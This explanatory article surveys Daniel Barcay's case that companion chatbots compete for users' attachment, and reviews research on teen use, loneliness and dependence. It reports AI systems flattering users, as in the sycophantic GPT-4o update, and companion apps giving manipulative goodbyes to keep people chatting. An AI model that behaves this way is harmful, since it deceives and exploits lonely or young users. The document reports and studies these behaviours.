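# Daniel Barcay on AI companions, attachment to chatbots and harm to young users

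## Who is Daniel Barcay, and what are companion chatbots?

Daniel Barcay is a technologist and podcast host who argues that the makers of AI chatbots now compete for their users' affection, much as social media companies competed for attention. In March 2024 he became executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that campaigns to change the incentives behind consumer technology. His main concern is companion chatbots, which are chatbots made or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Millions of people, many of them teenagers, talk to these chatbots every day. Some parents have sued the companies that make them over harm to their children.

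CHT worked on social media before it turned to AI. Its co-founder Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google, and in the early 2010s he was among the first to argue that the incentive to hold people's attention was shaping digital products. According to Project Liberty's *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* (2025), a newsletter interview with Barcay, CHT began in 2018 and worked with the makers of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media that reached 100 million people. When chatbots spread, Barcay told the newsletter, "we had this feeling of it was happening again." CHT takes sides in the disputes it comments on, and has supported three prominent court cases, including those over the deaths of the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Project Liberty is also a friendly interviewer, because CHT belongs to its alliance of partner organisations.

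Barcay earned a computer science degree from Pomona College in 2006 and began his career as a software engineer at Google, according to The Org's *Daniel Barcay*. His staff biography, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT)'s *Daniel Barcay*, lists work there on Google Earth, the location-sharing service Latitude and machine learning research. He then built predictive models of financial markets as chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, and later ran product teams at Planet Labs, which photographs the whole Earth daily by satellite. After that, he held a research fellowship at Antikythera, a programme on the philosophy of computing. He still led CHT when he went to Davos in early 2026. The former chief operating officer has since taken over his title, according to CHT's *Julie Guirado*, although Barcay's own biography still lists it as his.

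Barcay has done little clinical or academic work on human attachment. According to his biography, he has studied adult-developmental psychology and teaches leadership, but his standing rests mostly on having built products for very large numbers of people. On *Your Undivided Attention*, the CHT podcast he co-hosts, he often asks the questions while his guests supply the research, so it is easy to credit him with other people's findings.

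### Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

The chatbots at issue run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever a user types. The products differ mostly in what each company adds to the model (a persona, a memory, a face) and in what it tells customers the product is for.

Replika is the clearest example of a product built for companionship. Its makers have sold it since 2017 as a companion that sees the world through the user's eyes and always takes the user's side. The University of Copenhagen's *Fasten your seatbelt* describes features whose only use is to suggest an inner life, such as a diary the user can read and snapshots that the character sends "of herself". The article also reports that Replika had two million users in 2018 and more than ten million by 2021. Science Friday, an American radio programme,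 reported that roughly half a billion people worldwide have downloaded a companion chatbot, though many people download an app and never open it again.

Some users keep their AI companions for years. Sara Megan Kay found Replika in 2021 and launched "My Husband, the Replika" a year later. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), she says that most people who choose AI for companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." She now also uses other AI tools to talk with her AI husband, Jack, and to make pictures of him.

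Character.AI works more like a catalogue. The company supplies the model and the platform, and users write characters that anyone else can talk to. These include fictional figures and supposed professionals. For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers picked five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on the site and held an open-ended conversation about mental health with each. Someone looking for counselling can therefore end up talking to the same underlying model as someone looking for a game.

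The company no longer offers this to children. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reports that it announced the ban on 29 October 2025. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) quotes a statement from its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, calling the decision a "bold step forward". Studies and complaints about teenagers on Character.AI from before that date describe a product that the company has since closed to them.

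ChatGPT is a general assistant for writing, programming, answering questions and much else, but people can also confide in it without installing a companion app. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argues that general-purpose products can sustain "companion-like synthetic relationships". Its leading example is GPT-4o, the model OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024. On the first day, users remarked on its flirtatious tone and compared it to the AI love interest in the 2013 film *Her*. Snapchat's My AI falls somewhere between a general assistant and a companion app. It is a general chatbot, but since 2023 it has been part of an app where teenagers already talk to their friends.

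Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot therefore depends on how a person uses it, and estimates of how many people use it as a companion vary widely. Introducing a podcast episode in May 2025, Barcay wrote that the top use of generative AI that year was "personal companionship". The claim appears to come from a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked "therapy/companionship" first among uses. That category combines two rather different activities, and the ranking is based on posts in online forums, where people write about uses they find striking and seldom mention routine ones, such as asking for a recipe.

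Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had told Barcay something very different two weeks earlier. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, she described a study with OpenAI that drew on real ChatGPT conversations. Only a very small percentage of them involved people who treated the chatbot almost as a lover or a closest friend. Records of what people typed are much better evidence about ChatGPT use than a ranking of forum posts. But even a very small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a great many people, and the records don't cover Replika or Character.AI, as Maes began to point out herself.

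### Training, design and dependence

Much of the dispute depends on how a chatbot comes to behave as it does. After its first round of training, a language model will continue a piece of text in almost any direction, helpful or not. Developers usually turn it into a usable chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people rate highly. In the standard version, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.

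This process reinforces whatever raises the ratings, whether or not the developers wanted or noticed it, so nobody has to write an instruction such as "agree with the user". Barcay (2025) means this when he writes in *AI Is Capturing Interiority* that AI systems "are not built so much as grown".

Agreeing with users is one thing that raises ratings, and it can easily lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy includes flattery, as when a user pastes in a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. It also includes going along with a false belief. If a user insists that the neighbours are spying on him, a sycophantic model may help him work out how. Barcay made the same distinction on the podcast: "Not just flattering you but telling you what you want to hear." A chatbot can be sycophantic even with a flat tone and no persona.

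Anthropomorphic design is a separate matter, and companies choose it more deliberately. The term covers design choices that make a chatbot seem human, such as claims to have feelings, displays of empathy, personal "confessions" that invite the user to confide in return, or Replika's diary. Such features work on a habit people already have. Project Liberty's *Your brain thinks AI is human* (2025) recalls research from the 1990s in which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford found that people are polite to computers. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from 1966 that did little more than rephrase what its users typed, affected people too. (Barcay and his guests bring it up on the podcast, but place it a decade or more too late.)

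How a company describes its chatbot matters, as well as the chatbot's features. Pat Pataranutaporn, who runs an MIT research programme on AI and people with Maes, told Barcay about an experiment in which three groups talked to the same chatbot. The researchers told one group that it had empathy and cared for them, another that it was manipulative and wanted to sell them a subscription, and the third that it was just computer code. People talked to the chatbot differently depending on what they had been told, and its replies changed in turn. This suggests that calling a product a friend who cares is itself anthropomorphic design, even if the software stays the same.

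Engagement and emotional dependence are also easy to confuse. Engagement means how long and how often people use a product, and companies often treat it as a measure of success. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort to the point where its absence causes distress or it displaces other relationships. A programmer may use a chatbot eight hours a day without depending on it emotionally, while someone who talks to one for twenty minutes each night may have stopped calling anyone. After Character.AI shut out minors, one teenager said, "I cried over it for days". This is distress at an absence, but a single remark isn't enough to establish how deep the reliance was or how long it lasted. Usage logs alone aren't enough to identify dependence either, because they don't cover the rest of a person's life.

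### How many teenagers use them

The most often repeated figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. The survey found that 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. Chance could move these results by roughly three percentage points either way, which hardly matters here.

The definition matters more because it is so broad. Common Sense Media described companions to teenagers as digital friends or characters they could talk with whenever they wanted, and distinguished them from assistants that mainly answer questions. A personal conversation with ChatGPT could count, as could role-play with a cartoon villain, even if the teenager tried it only once out of curiosity. "Regularly" meant a few times a month or more. The 72% is therefore a fair estimate of how many teenagers have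 come across this kind of conversation, but a poor estimate of how many have an AI friend. Later accounts tend to drop this distinction. *A regulatory reckoning*, from the newsletter AZ AI Agenda, reports that over 70% of teenagers use a chatbot "as a companion".

Estimates are lower when surveys ask narrower questions. The American Prospect, an American political magazine, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which around 30% of teenagers used AI chatbots daily and more than half had used ChatGPT. Pew counted chatbots of every kind, so these figures include use for homework. The magazine also reports that about one teenager in eight relies on AI companions for mental health advice. That is much closer to the behaviour that worries Barcay, and one in eight would still mean several children in an ordinary school class.

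None of these numbers measures emotional dependence. Common Sense Media also did its survey in early 2025, before Character.AI closed its chatbots to minors. Some of those teenagers will have stopped using companion chatbots since, and others will have switched to ChatGPT or a smaller app, but the survey can't show how many did each.

### What Barcay has said, and where

Barcay has made his case in podcast episodes, articles and talks, mostly within a single year. In order of date, the main ones are:

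- 25 April 2025: a panel with Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who studies people's relationships with technology, and Justin McLeod, then head of the dating app Hinge. Barcay hosted it before an audience of therapists at a conference run by the psychotherapist Esther Perel. CHT released an edited recording on 30 May as the Center for Humane Technology's *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025).
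- 15 May 2025: the interview with Maes and Pataranutaporn, which is episode 110 of *Your Undivided Attention*.
- 15 August 2025: *AI Is Capturing Interiority*, an essay for the online magazine *Persuasion* and a rare chance to read the argument at length in his own words.
- 17 September 2025: Harvest Series' *From Social Media to AI* (2025), a podcast interview that Rose Claverie recorded with him in Turkey. It ranges from flattery and AI partners to legal liability.
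- 28 October 2025: the Project Liberty interview. It mixes quotations from Barcay with the newsletter's own commentary, and "intimacy economy" is the newsletter's phrase.
- 26 November 2025: Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, an opinion article for the website Tech Policy Press.
- Early 2026: Human Change House's *Monetizing Attachment*, a panel in Davos, where he spoke alongside Harris, the law professor Gaia Bernstein and two others.
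- 21 February 2026: a talk at Synapse, a conference in Gurugram, India. The organisers published it as Synapse's *We need a new phrase* (2026), and the phrase they had in mind was "AI attachment disorders". It is a coinage, and doctors do not use it as a diagnosis.

In August 2025 Barcay was calling the larger phenomenon a "race for intimacy". By around the time of the Davos meeting, his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had settled on the term "attachment economy", which it used in the title of *Welcome to the Attachment Economy*. An attachment economy is a market in which companies profit from users' emotional bonds with AI products, as advertising-funded platforms profit from attention. Academics have separately reached a similar idea. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe companion products that turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative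 design.

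## Why does Barcay think chatbots make people dependent?

Barcay's argument starts with social media, where platforms that sold advertising earned more the longer people stayed, so they built endless feeds and promoted whatever provoked the most outrage. In his May 2025 interview with Maes and Pataranutaporn for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he said that chatbot makers still want to maximise engagement, but that conversation affects people more deeply than a feed does. Companies that used to compete for attention, he said, are now in a "race for our affection and even our intimacy".

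He doubts that users' own choices will correct this. He said he would like to want to fall asleep reading textbooks, but he actually seems to want to scroll through YouTube. In a competitive market, products that serve users' impulses may well beat products that serve what they want on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with a smoker who wants a cigarette now and also wants to quit. Its eight hypothesized causes of harmful companions, which it doesn't test, include serving the immediate wish, commercial incentives and training for engagement.

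An incentive doesn't make anyone dependent by itself, so Barcay also needs an account of what chatbots do to the people who use them.

### Improvisation and codependency

Barcay compares the way a language model continues a conversation to improvised theatre. The model uses cues from the user to work out what character they expect, then plays it. He likens this to codependency, a psychological term for a relationship in which one person gives up their own needs and judgement to keep the other's approval. For example, if a user describes her sister as selfish, the chatbot may call her selfish too.

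Barcay thinks chatbots can make people dependent without anyone intending it. He accepts that some companies might set out to divide people, but he also worries about what models learn to do by accident. The Center for Humane Technology was less careful in January 2026, when its newsletter described AI systems as "literally programmed to exploit human attachment for profit". That is a much stronger claim and needs evidence about what developers meant to do.

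Maes added in the interview that social media sorted people into groups that shared a view of the world, but someone who talks mostly to a sycophantic chatbot could drift into a view that nobody else holds. She called such isolated views "bubbles of one".

In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) put more weight on anthropomorphic design. Drawing on research in psychiatry, psychology and other fields, they argue that a chatbot's show of warmth and empathy can make users emotionally reliant on it. They acknowledge some evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness and improve mood in the short term.

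### "The pornography of human relationships"

Barcay describes a companion that is always available, never needs the user's attention and puts the user at the centre of the world. Friends get tired and have bad days, and part of friendship is putting up with this. A companion lets people enjoy being listened to without having to listen in return. Barcay fears that people will find it too easy to give up on the harder kind of relationship. He also compared chatbots to the laugh track on a sitcom, which makes someone watching alone feel that they have company.

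The phrase fits ChatGPT better than it fits some companion apps, which do express needs. Knox and colleagues cite reports of Replika users who felt they had to look after their companion's feelings and felt guilty about deleting it or leaving it idle. One Reddit user wrote of wanting to be sure the companion would be all right if the conversations ever stopped. Guilt, like convenience, can keep a person using a product. Knox and colleagues also point out that these relationships have no natural end, because software doesn't grow old or die.

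### Secrets and go-betweens

People tell companion chatbots a great deal about themselves. Barcay thinks it is "fantastic" for a chatbot to know a user's life and goals, provided that both the model and the business behind it serve the user. Otherwise, he thinks the chatbot can use that knowledge as a con man would, to win the user's trust and then betray it. For example, a chatbot that knows about a quarrel with a parent could encourage the user to ring home, or it could present itself as the only one who understands.

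Barcay also expected people to start reaching each other through AI assistants. For example, he would ask his assistant to get Maes to an event, and she would ask hers whom she needed to answer. If both assistants told their owners what they wanted to hear, each person would get a slightly false picture of the other. Pataranutaporn added that people who always have a machine to make their angry messages polite may lose the ability to do it themselves. Maes mentioned experiments by her own group and by Mor Naaman at Cornell in which AI suggestions changed people's beliefs without their noticing. Those experiments make the worry plausible, but Barcay was forecasting and gave no example of a friendship harmed in this way.

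### Rewarding time instead of approval

Barcay's most technical worry is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He said developers train models on how much a person liked an answer "or even worse, how many milliseconds they just continued to engage". These two signals can favour different answers.

Suppose a user writes that she feels low and has nobody to talk to. Reply A suggests that she ring a friend. Users give replies like this an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, and the chat lasts another 2 minutes. Reply B asks a string of sympathetic questions. It gets a rating of 4.0 and keeps her talking for another 20 minutes. A developer who rewards ratings alone will train the model towards A. Now suppose the developer adds 0.05 points for every extra minute:

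- Reply A scores 4.4 + (2 × 0.05) = 4.5.
- Reply B scores 4.0 + (20 × 0.05) = 5.0.

The model now learns to prefer B, although users liked it less. A much smaller bonus would have the same effect, because B scores higher whenever each minute adds more than about 0.022 points.

Standard RLHF trains a model on ratings or preferences and doesn't reward it for the time users spend chatting. A company would have to choose to add that reward, which is the case Barcay calls "even worse". Ratings aren't a safe signal either, because sycophantic replies can get high ratings, and real users might not prefer the reply that sends them to a friend.

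### What OpenAI and Chai rewarded

Something like this happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

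OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the sycophancy. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

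This is good evidence for Barcay's claim that a model can learn to please people in harmful ways without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence about engagement, because OpenAI doesn't say that it rewarded time spent, and mentions "usage patterns" only as one of the things it looks at when it tests a new model on a small number of users. Engagement could still influence the choice of model at that stage. If a company kept releasing whichever version people used most, its chatbots would gradually become harder to stop using, even if it never rewarded time spent during training.

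Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, did optimise for engagement, and published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a language model that was small even then. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and a separate reward model chose which one to send. In the basic version, the reward model was trained on past conversations to predict whether the user would write back. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so this was not reinforcement learning, though the company saw it as a first step in that direction.

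In live tests, adding a reward model lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without one. The version that retained the most users also avoided replies that users would ask the chatbot to redo, and it raised the number still active on day thirty by about 30%. Rewarding approval had a much smaller effect on conversation length than rewarding continued conversation. Reward models that predicted users' star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%, compared with about 50% for the best model that predicted whether users would continue. The comparison is rough because the tests took place at different times and 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which left little to learn from.

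The same paper also complicates Barcay's account, because the replies that lengthened conversations most didn't always do the most to bring people back. A reward model that only avoided unwanted replies lengthened conversations by about 4% and raised thirty-day retention by 25%, while one that only predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 24% but raised retention by 12%. Irvine and colleagues treated long conversations as a sign that users were enjoying themselves, and didn't measure loneliness or dependence.

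### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

If the pursuit of engagement shapes companion apps, it should be easiest to see when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested this on six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

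| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, the figure people usually quote. It leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and including Flourish would lower the average to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. Chai's low rate doesn't fit the expectation that a company that rewards long conversations will produce the clingiest goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its system after 2023.

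De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for fifteen minutes to a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. On average, those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but not by as much. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, and enjoyment explained none. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

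These results support Barcay's point about the incentive. A companion can keep people talking after they want to leave, without giving them anything they enjoy. The most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing", was also the safest for the company. In a further experiment, it did not make people more inclined to quit the app, while coercive or needy replies did.

These results are much weaker evidence about affection. In another experiment, the "one more thing" line worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't require a bond between the user and the companion. Staying an extra minute and a half in a single session is also far short of dependence. All the participants were adults. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether companies designed these tactics or whether they emerged in training.

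### From attention to attachment

In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026), Zak Stein, who co-founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, tries to explain why affection might be a more dangerous thing to compete for than attention. The center's written summary, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, distinguishes attention, which is where a person looks, from attachment, which is the system through which infants bond with their caregivers. Those early bonds become a template for later relationships. A company that captures attention takes up someone's time, but one that captures attachment can change whom they turn to for comfort.

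Stein thinks the capture of attention and the capture of attachment also need different treatment. He compares the first to substance abuse and the second to a bad relationship, which people leave slowly and with grief. He answers the objection that children have always loved teddy bears by saying that a bear never claims to be real. It helps a child learn to calm down while a parent is away, and a healthy child would still choose the parent over the bear.

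This gives the attachment economy a psychological side that Barcay's talk of a race lacks. The step from attention to attachment is also no longer unique to CHT. It appears in the publisher's description of *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) by Turkle, the sociologist who joined Barcay on stage in April 2025. But Stein's larger claims go well beyond the evidence from the companion apps. For instance, he hypothesizes that spending long hours trying to read a mind that isn't there can bring on states like psychosis. Barcay's argument doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

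Stein also speaks of "subclinical attachment disorders", meaning that people come to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with other people. "Subclinical" means below the threshold for a diagnosis. A month after the episode, Barcay proposed the phrase "AI attachment disorders" in a talk at Synapse, which drops that qualification and makes a new term sound like an established illness. Without agreed criteria, nobody can say how many people have such a disorder.

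Researchers can measure attachment to AI without calling it a disorder. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed a questionnaire for this purpose in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People with higher scores tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but also to report more positive wellbeing. These correlations don't establish how attachment affects people, but they make it hard to treat a strong attachment as an illness in itself.

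### Loneliness and subscriptions

Some critics think Barcay and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) have the order of events wrong. A therapist who commented on CHT's summary argued that decades of policy had already isolated people before companies began selling them substitutes for companionship. On this view, AI companions are a "symptom and accelerant" of broken attachments, and better product design won't rebuild the ties people have lost. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* similarly describes Americans eating alone more than ever and private companies profiting from loneliness.

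This is a serious objection to any claim that chatbots created the problem, but Barcay's argument requires only that they make dependence more likely or more severe, which is all the word "accelerant" implies. CHT accepts that many people were already lonely, and partly blames social media. In the goodbye experiments, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different replies, so prior loneliness is unlikely to explain why some groups stayed longer. The trial that MIT ran with OpenAI bears more directly on the harder question of whether months of use make people lonelier.

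The other objection is that a company that charges its users has less need to sell their attention to advertisers. Pataranutaporn suggested in the interview that paying customers should, at least in theory, have more control. Maes replied that companies that charge for subscriptions still have other motives. They still want personal data, which they can sell or use for training. Memory also makes a chatbot harder to leave, because users who switch to a rival have to explain their lives all over again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced that ChatGPT would remember more of its users' earlier conversations.

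The figures for the companion apps partly fit both views. Manipulative goodbyes averaged 43% on the three apps with advertising and 29% on Replika and Character.AI, which had no advertising but sold premium features. Five apps are too few to settle the matter, and Chai doesn't fit the pattern. When users pay a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in no more money, but a customer who can't bear to cancel is worth a great deal. Subscriptions may therefore give companies less reason to compete for users' attention and more reason to compete for their attachment.

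## What does research show about dependence and harm to young users?

Much of the research on dependence has studied adults, including the trial that Barcay discussed with Maes and Pataranutaporn in May 2025. He called it "a big deal" because there was so little good data on how regular chatbot use affects people. Its main finding does not prove that chatbots make people lonely, though it is easy to misread that way.

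### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of task, making nine groups. ChatGPT answered in text, spoke with an engaging personality, or spoke with a more distant, professional one. Some people received a daily prompt on a personal subject, such as their most treasured memory, some received one on a practical subject, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked.

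Questionnaires measured loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5). The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so the results don't include any earlier change in either.

In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions, though with about 109 people in each group, they could have missed small effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes.

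An earlier account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gave more favorable results for the voice versions. It reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after controlling for how long each person used the chatbot. That adjustment can undo some of the random assignment, because the version people got may affect how long they use it. Among the top tenth of users by time, the most common group was the one with the engaging voice and no set topic.

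On average, people finished the month less lonely but socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

Pataranutaporn told Barcay that the benefits faded once people passed a "certain threshold" of use, but the published results don't include one. Phang and colleagues describe a trend in which longer use was associated with less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use. The changes were clearest among the heaviest users, who were a small part of the sample because most people did little more than the required five minutes a day.

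The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot and a task, but people decided how long to talk. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week. By the fourth week she is lonelier, and because her evenings are free she talks to ChatGPT for forty minutes a day instead of five. Her results would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had made lonely. Knowing how lonely she was at the start wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because her friend left afterwards.

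In the interview, Maes told Barcay that they didn't know whether loneliness was a cause or an effect of chatbot use. She said it might be both, since lonely people might spend more time with chatbots, which might then make them lonelier. Barcay then suggested that a chatbot can become "a replacement for your sociality" instead of adding to it, though he called this only "one of the coherent theories". MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was also wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

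One study offers some support for the loop that Maes described. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes the research, in which lonely people seemed to turn to chatbots for companionship, and that use seemed to make them lonelier over time. The researchers called their analyses exploratory, and in one of them, increased chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later.

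In the MIT and OpenAI trial, more than 40% of conversations in the groups with personal prompts involved emotional support. A later paper from the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that this support shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to for support, even when they had not chosen it. This bears on Barcay's worry more directly than the link with time does, because the researchers assigned the topics, but people may not act on their preferences.

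### How often people treat ChatGPT as a friend

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside the trial. They used automated classifiers, which are language models set up to check a conversation for a particular feature, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey". Running the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations produced roughly 36 million results, which may be the source of the "40 million" conversations Pataranutaporn mentioned to Barcay.

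The researchers looked mainly at people who used ChatGPT's voice mode very heavily, because they expected emotional use to be most common there. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most never or almost never set off most of the classifiers. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little over the period. Small groups became either more or less emotional with the chatbot, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the change.

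Affectionate use of ChatGPT was therefore rare in late 2024, when the researchers began collecting these data. Dependence may have been more common, because someone can rely on a chatbot every night without either side using a pet name. Still, the rarity of affectionate use suggests that an average across all users would hide the people Barcay is worried about. In a survey of about 4,000 voice users, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did were more likely to seek support from it and express affection.

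### Do companions relieve loneliness?

To test whether chatbots change how lonely people are, researchers need to give some people a chatbot and others something else to do. The most encouraging result comes from a randomised study of 120 college students with severe loneliness, described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. One group used Replika for emotional support and help with their studies, following a detailed plan that included regularly telling the chatbot how they felt. Some of the benefit may have come from the plan, and few people use a companion app in such an organised way.

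Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites an even more favourable finding, that an AI companion can relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. If that is right, a companion could be valuable to someone who has nobody to talk to on a given evening. The finding doesn't show what happens after weeks of daily use.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot with people who played word games. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. However, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots quickly reduce people's desire for company, although it could also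 mean that the conversations left users wanting something more.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared texting a supportive chatbot with texting a human stranger. Students who texted another student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely, according to Thomas's article *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*, written for the technology news site 404 Media. Those who messaged a chatbot became about 2% less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

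These experiments suggest that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does most adults little harm. They also give little reason to recommend a chatbot for loneliness when another person is available. None tested the effects of talking to a companion for hours a day over many months.

### Confiding in a companion

The largest body of evidence on people who use companions in earnest comes from a Stanford-led team studying Character.AI. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the site, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

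Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users who used the site equally intensively. The difference was about as large as that between single people and people in relationships (coefficients of −0.48 and −0.47). In general, more intensive use went with higher well-being. However, the intensity measure partly reflected how proud people were of using chatbots, and the link disappeared when the researchers used chat histories to identify companionship.

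Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves tended to have lower well-being. Between friends, disclosure usually goes with closeness and better well-being, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that confiding in a chatbot may not bring the same benefits. They also offer the simpler explanation that people who are already struggling have more painful things to say. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

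The finding about confiding is also less certain than the one about companionship. It is based on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main use. When the researchers instead identified companionship use from people's own descriptions, the extra association with confiding was no longer statistically significant.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a university news article, overstates the research, which was a one-time survey and can't establish that companions worsen anything. In the paper's figures, intense use was associated with higher well-being, more strongly among people with small social networks, but the article says it was associated with poor well-being in that group. The researchers found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and that this didn't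 seem to make up for the missing ties.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and 439 of them completed a second survey about a year after the first. Heavy users in the first survey tended to be heavy users in the second, and heavy users in the second spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Barcay's replacement theory predicts this pattern, but the effects are small. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensely went with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a very weak link, roughly −0.02, between intensity of use and well-being through time spent with people.

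The order of events is uncertain as well. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use rose before that time fell. After adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, they found no direct link between chatbot use at the start and well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return, and the most intensive chatbot users were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the people most at risk may still be missing from the results.

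Members of the same team helped write Stanford's September 2026 report, *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026). It describes benefits such as reduced loneliness and practice in social skills, and risks of dependency, isolation and manipulation, and treats the overall effect as an open question. The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It is a useful guide to what specialists disagree about, but it draws on the Character.AI survey, so it doesn't independently confirm the survey's results.

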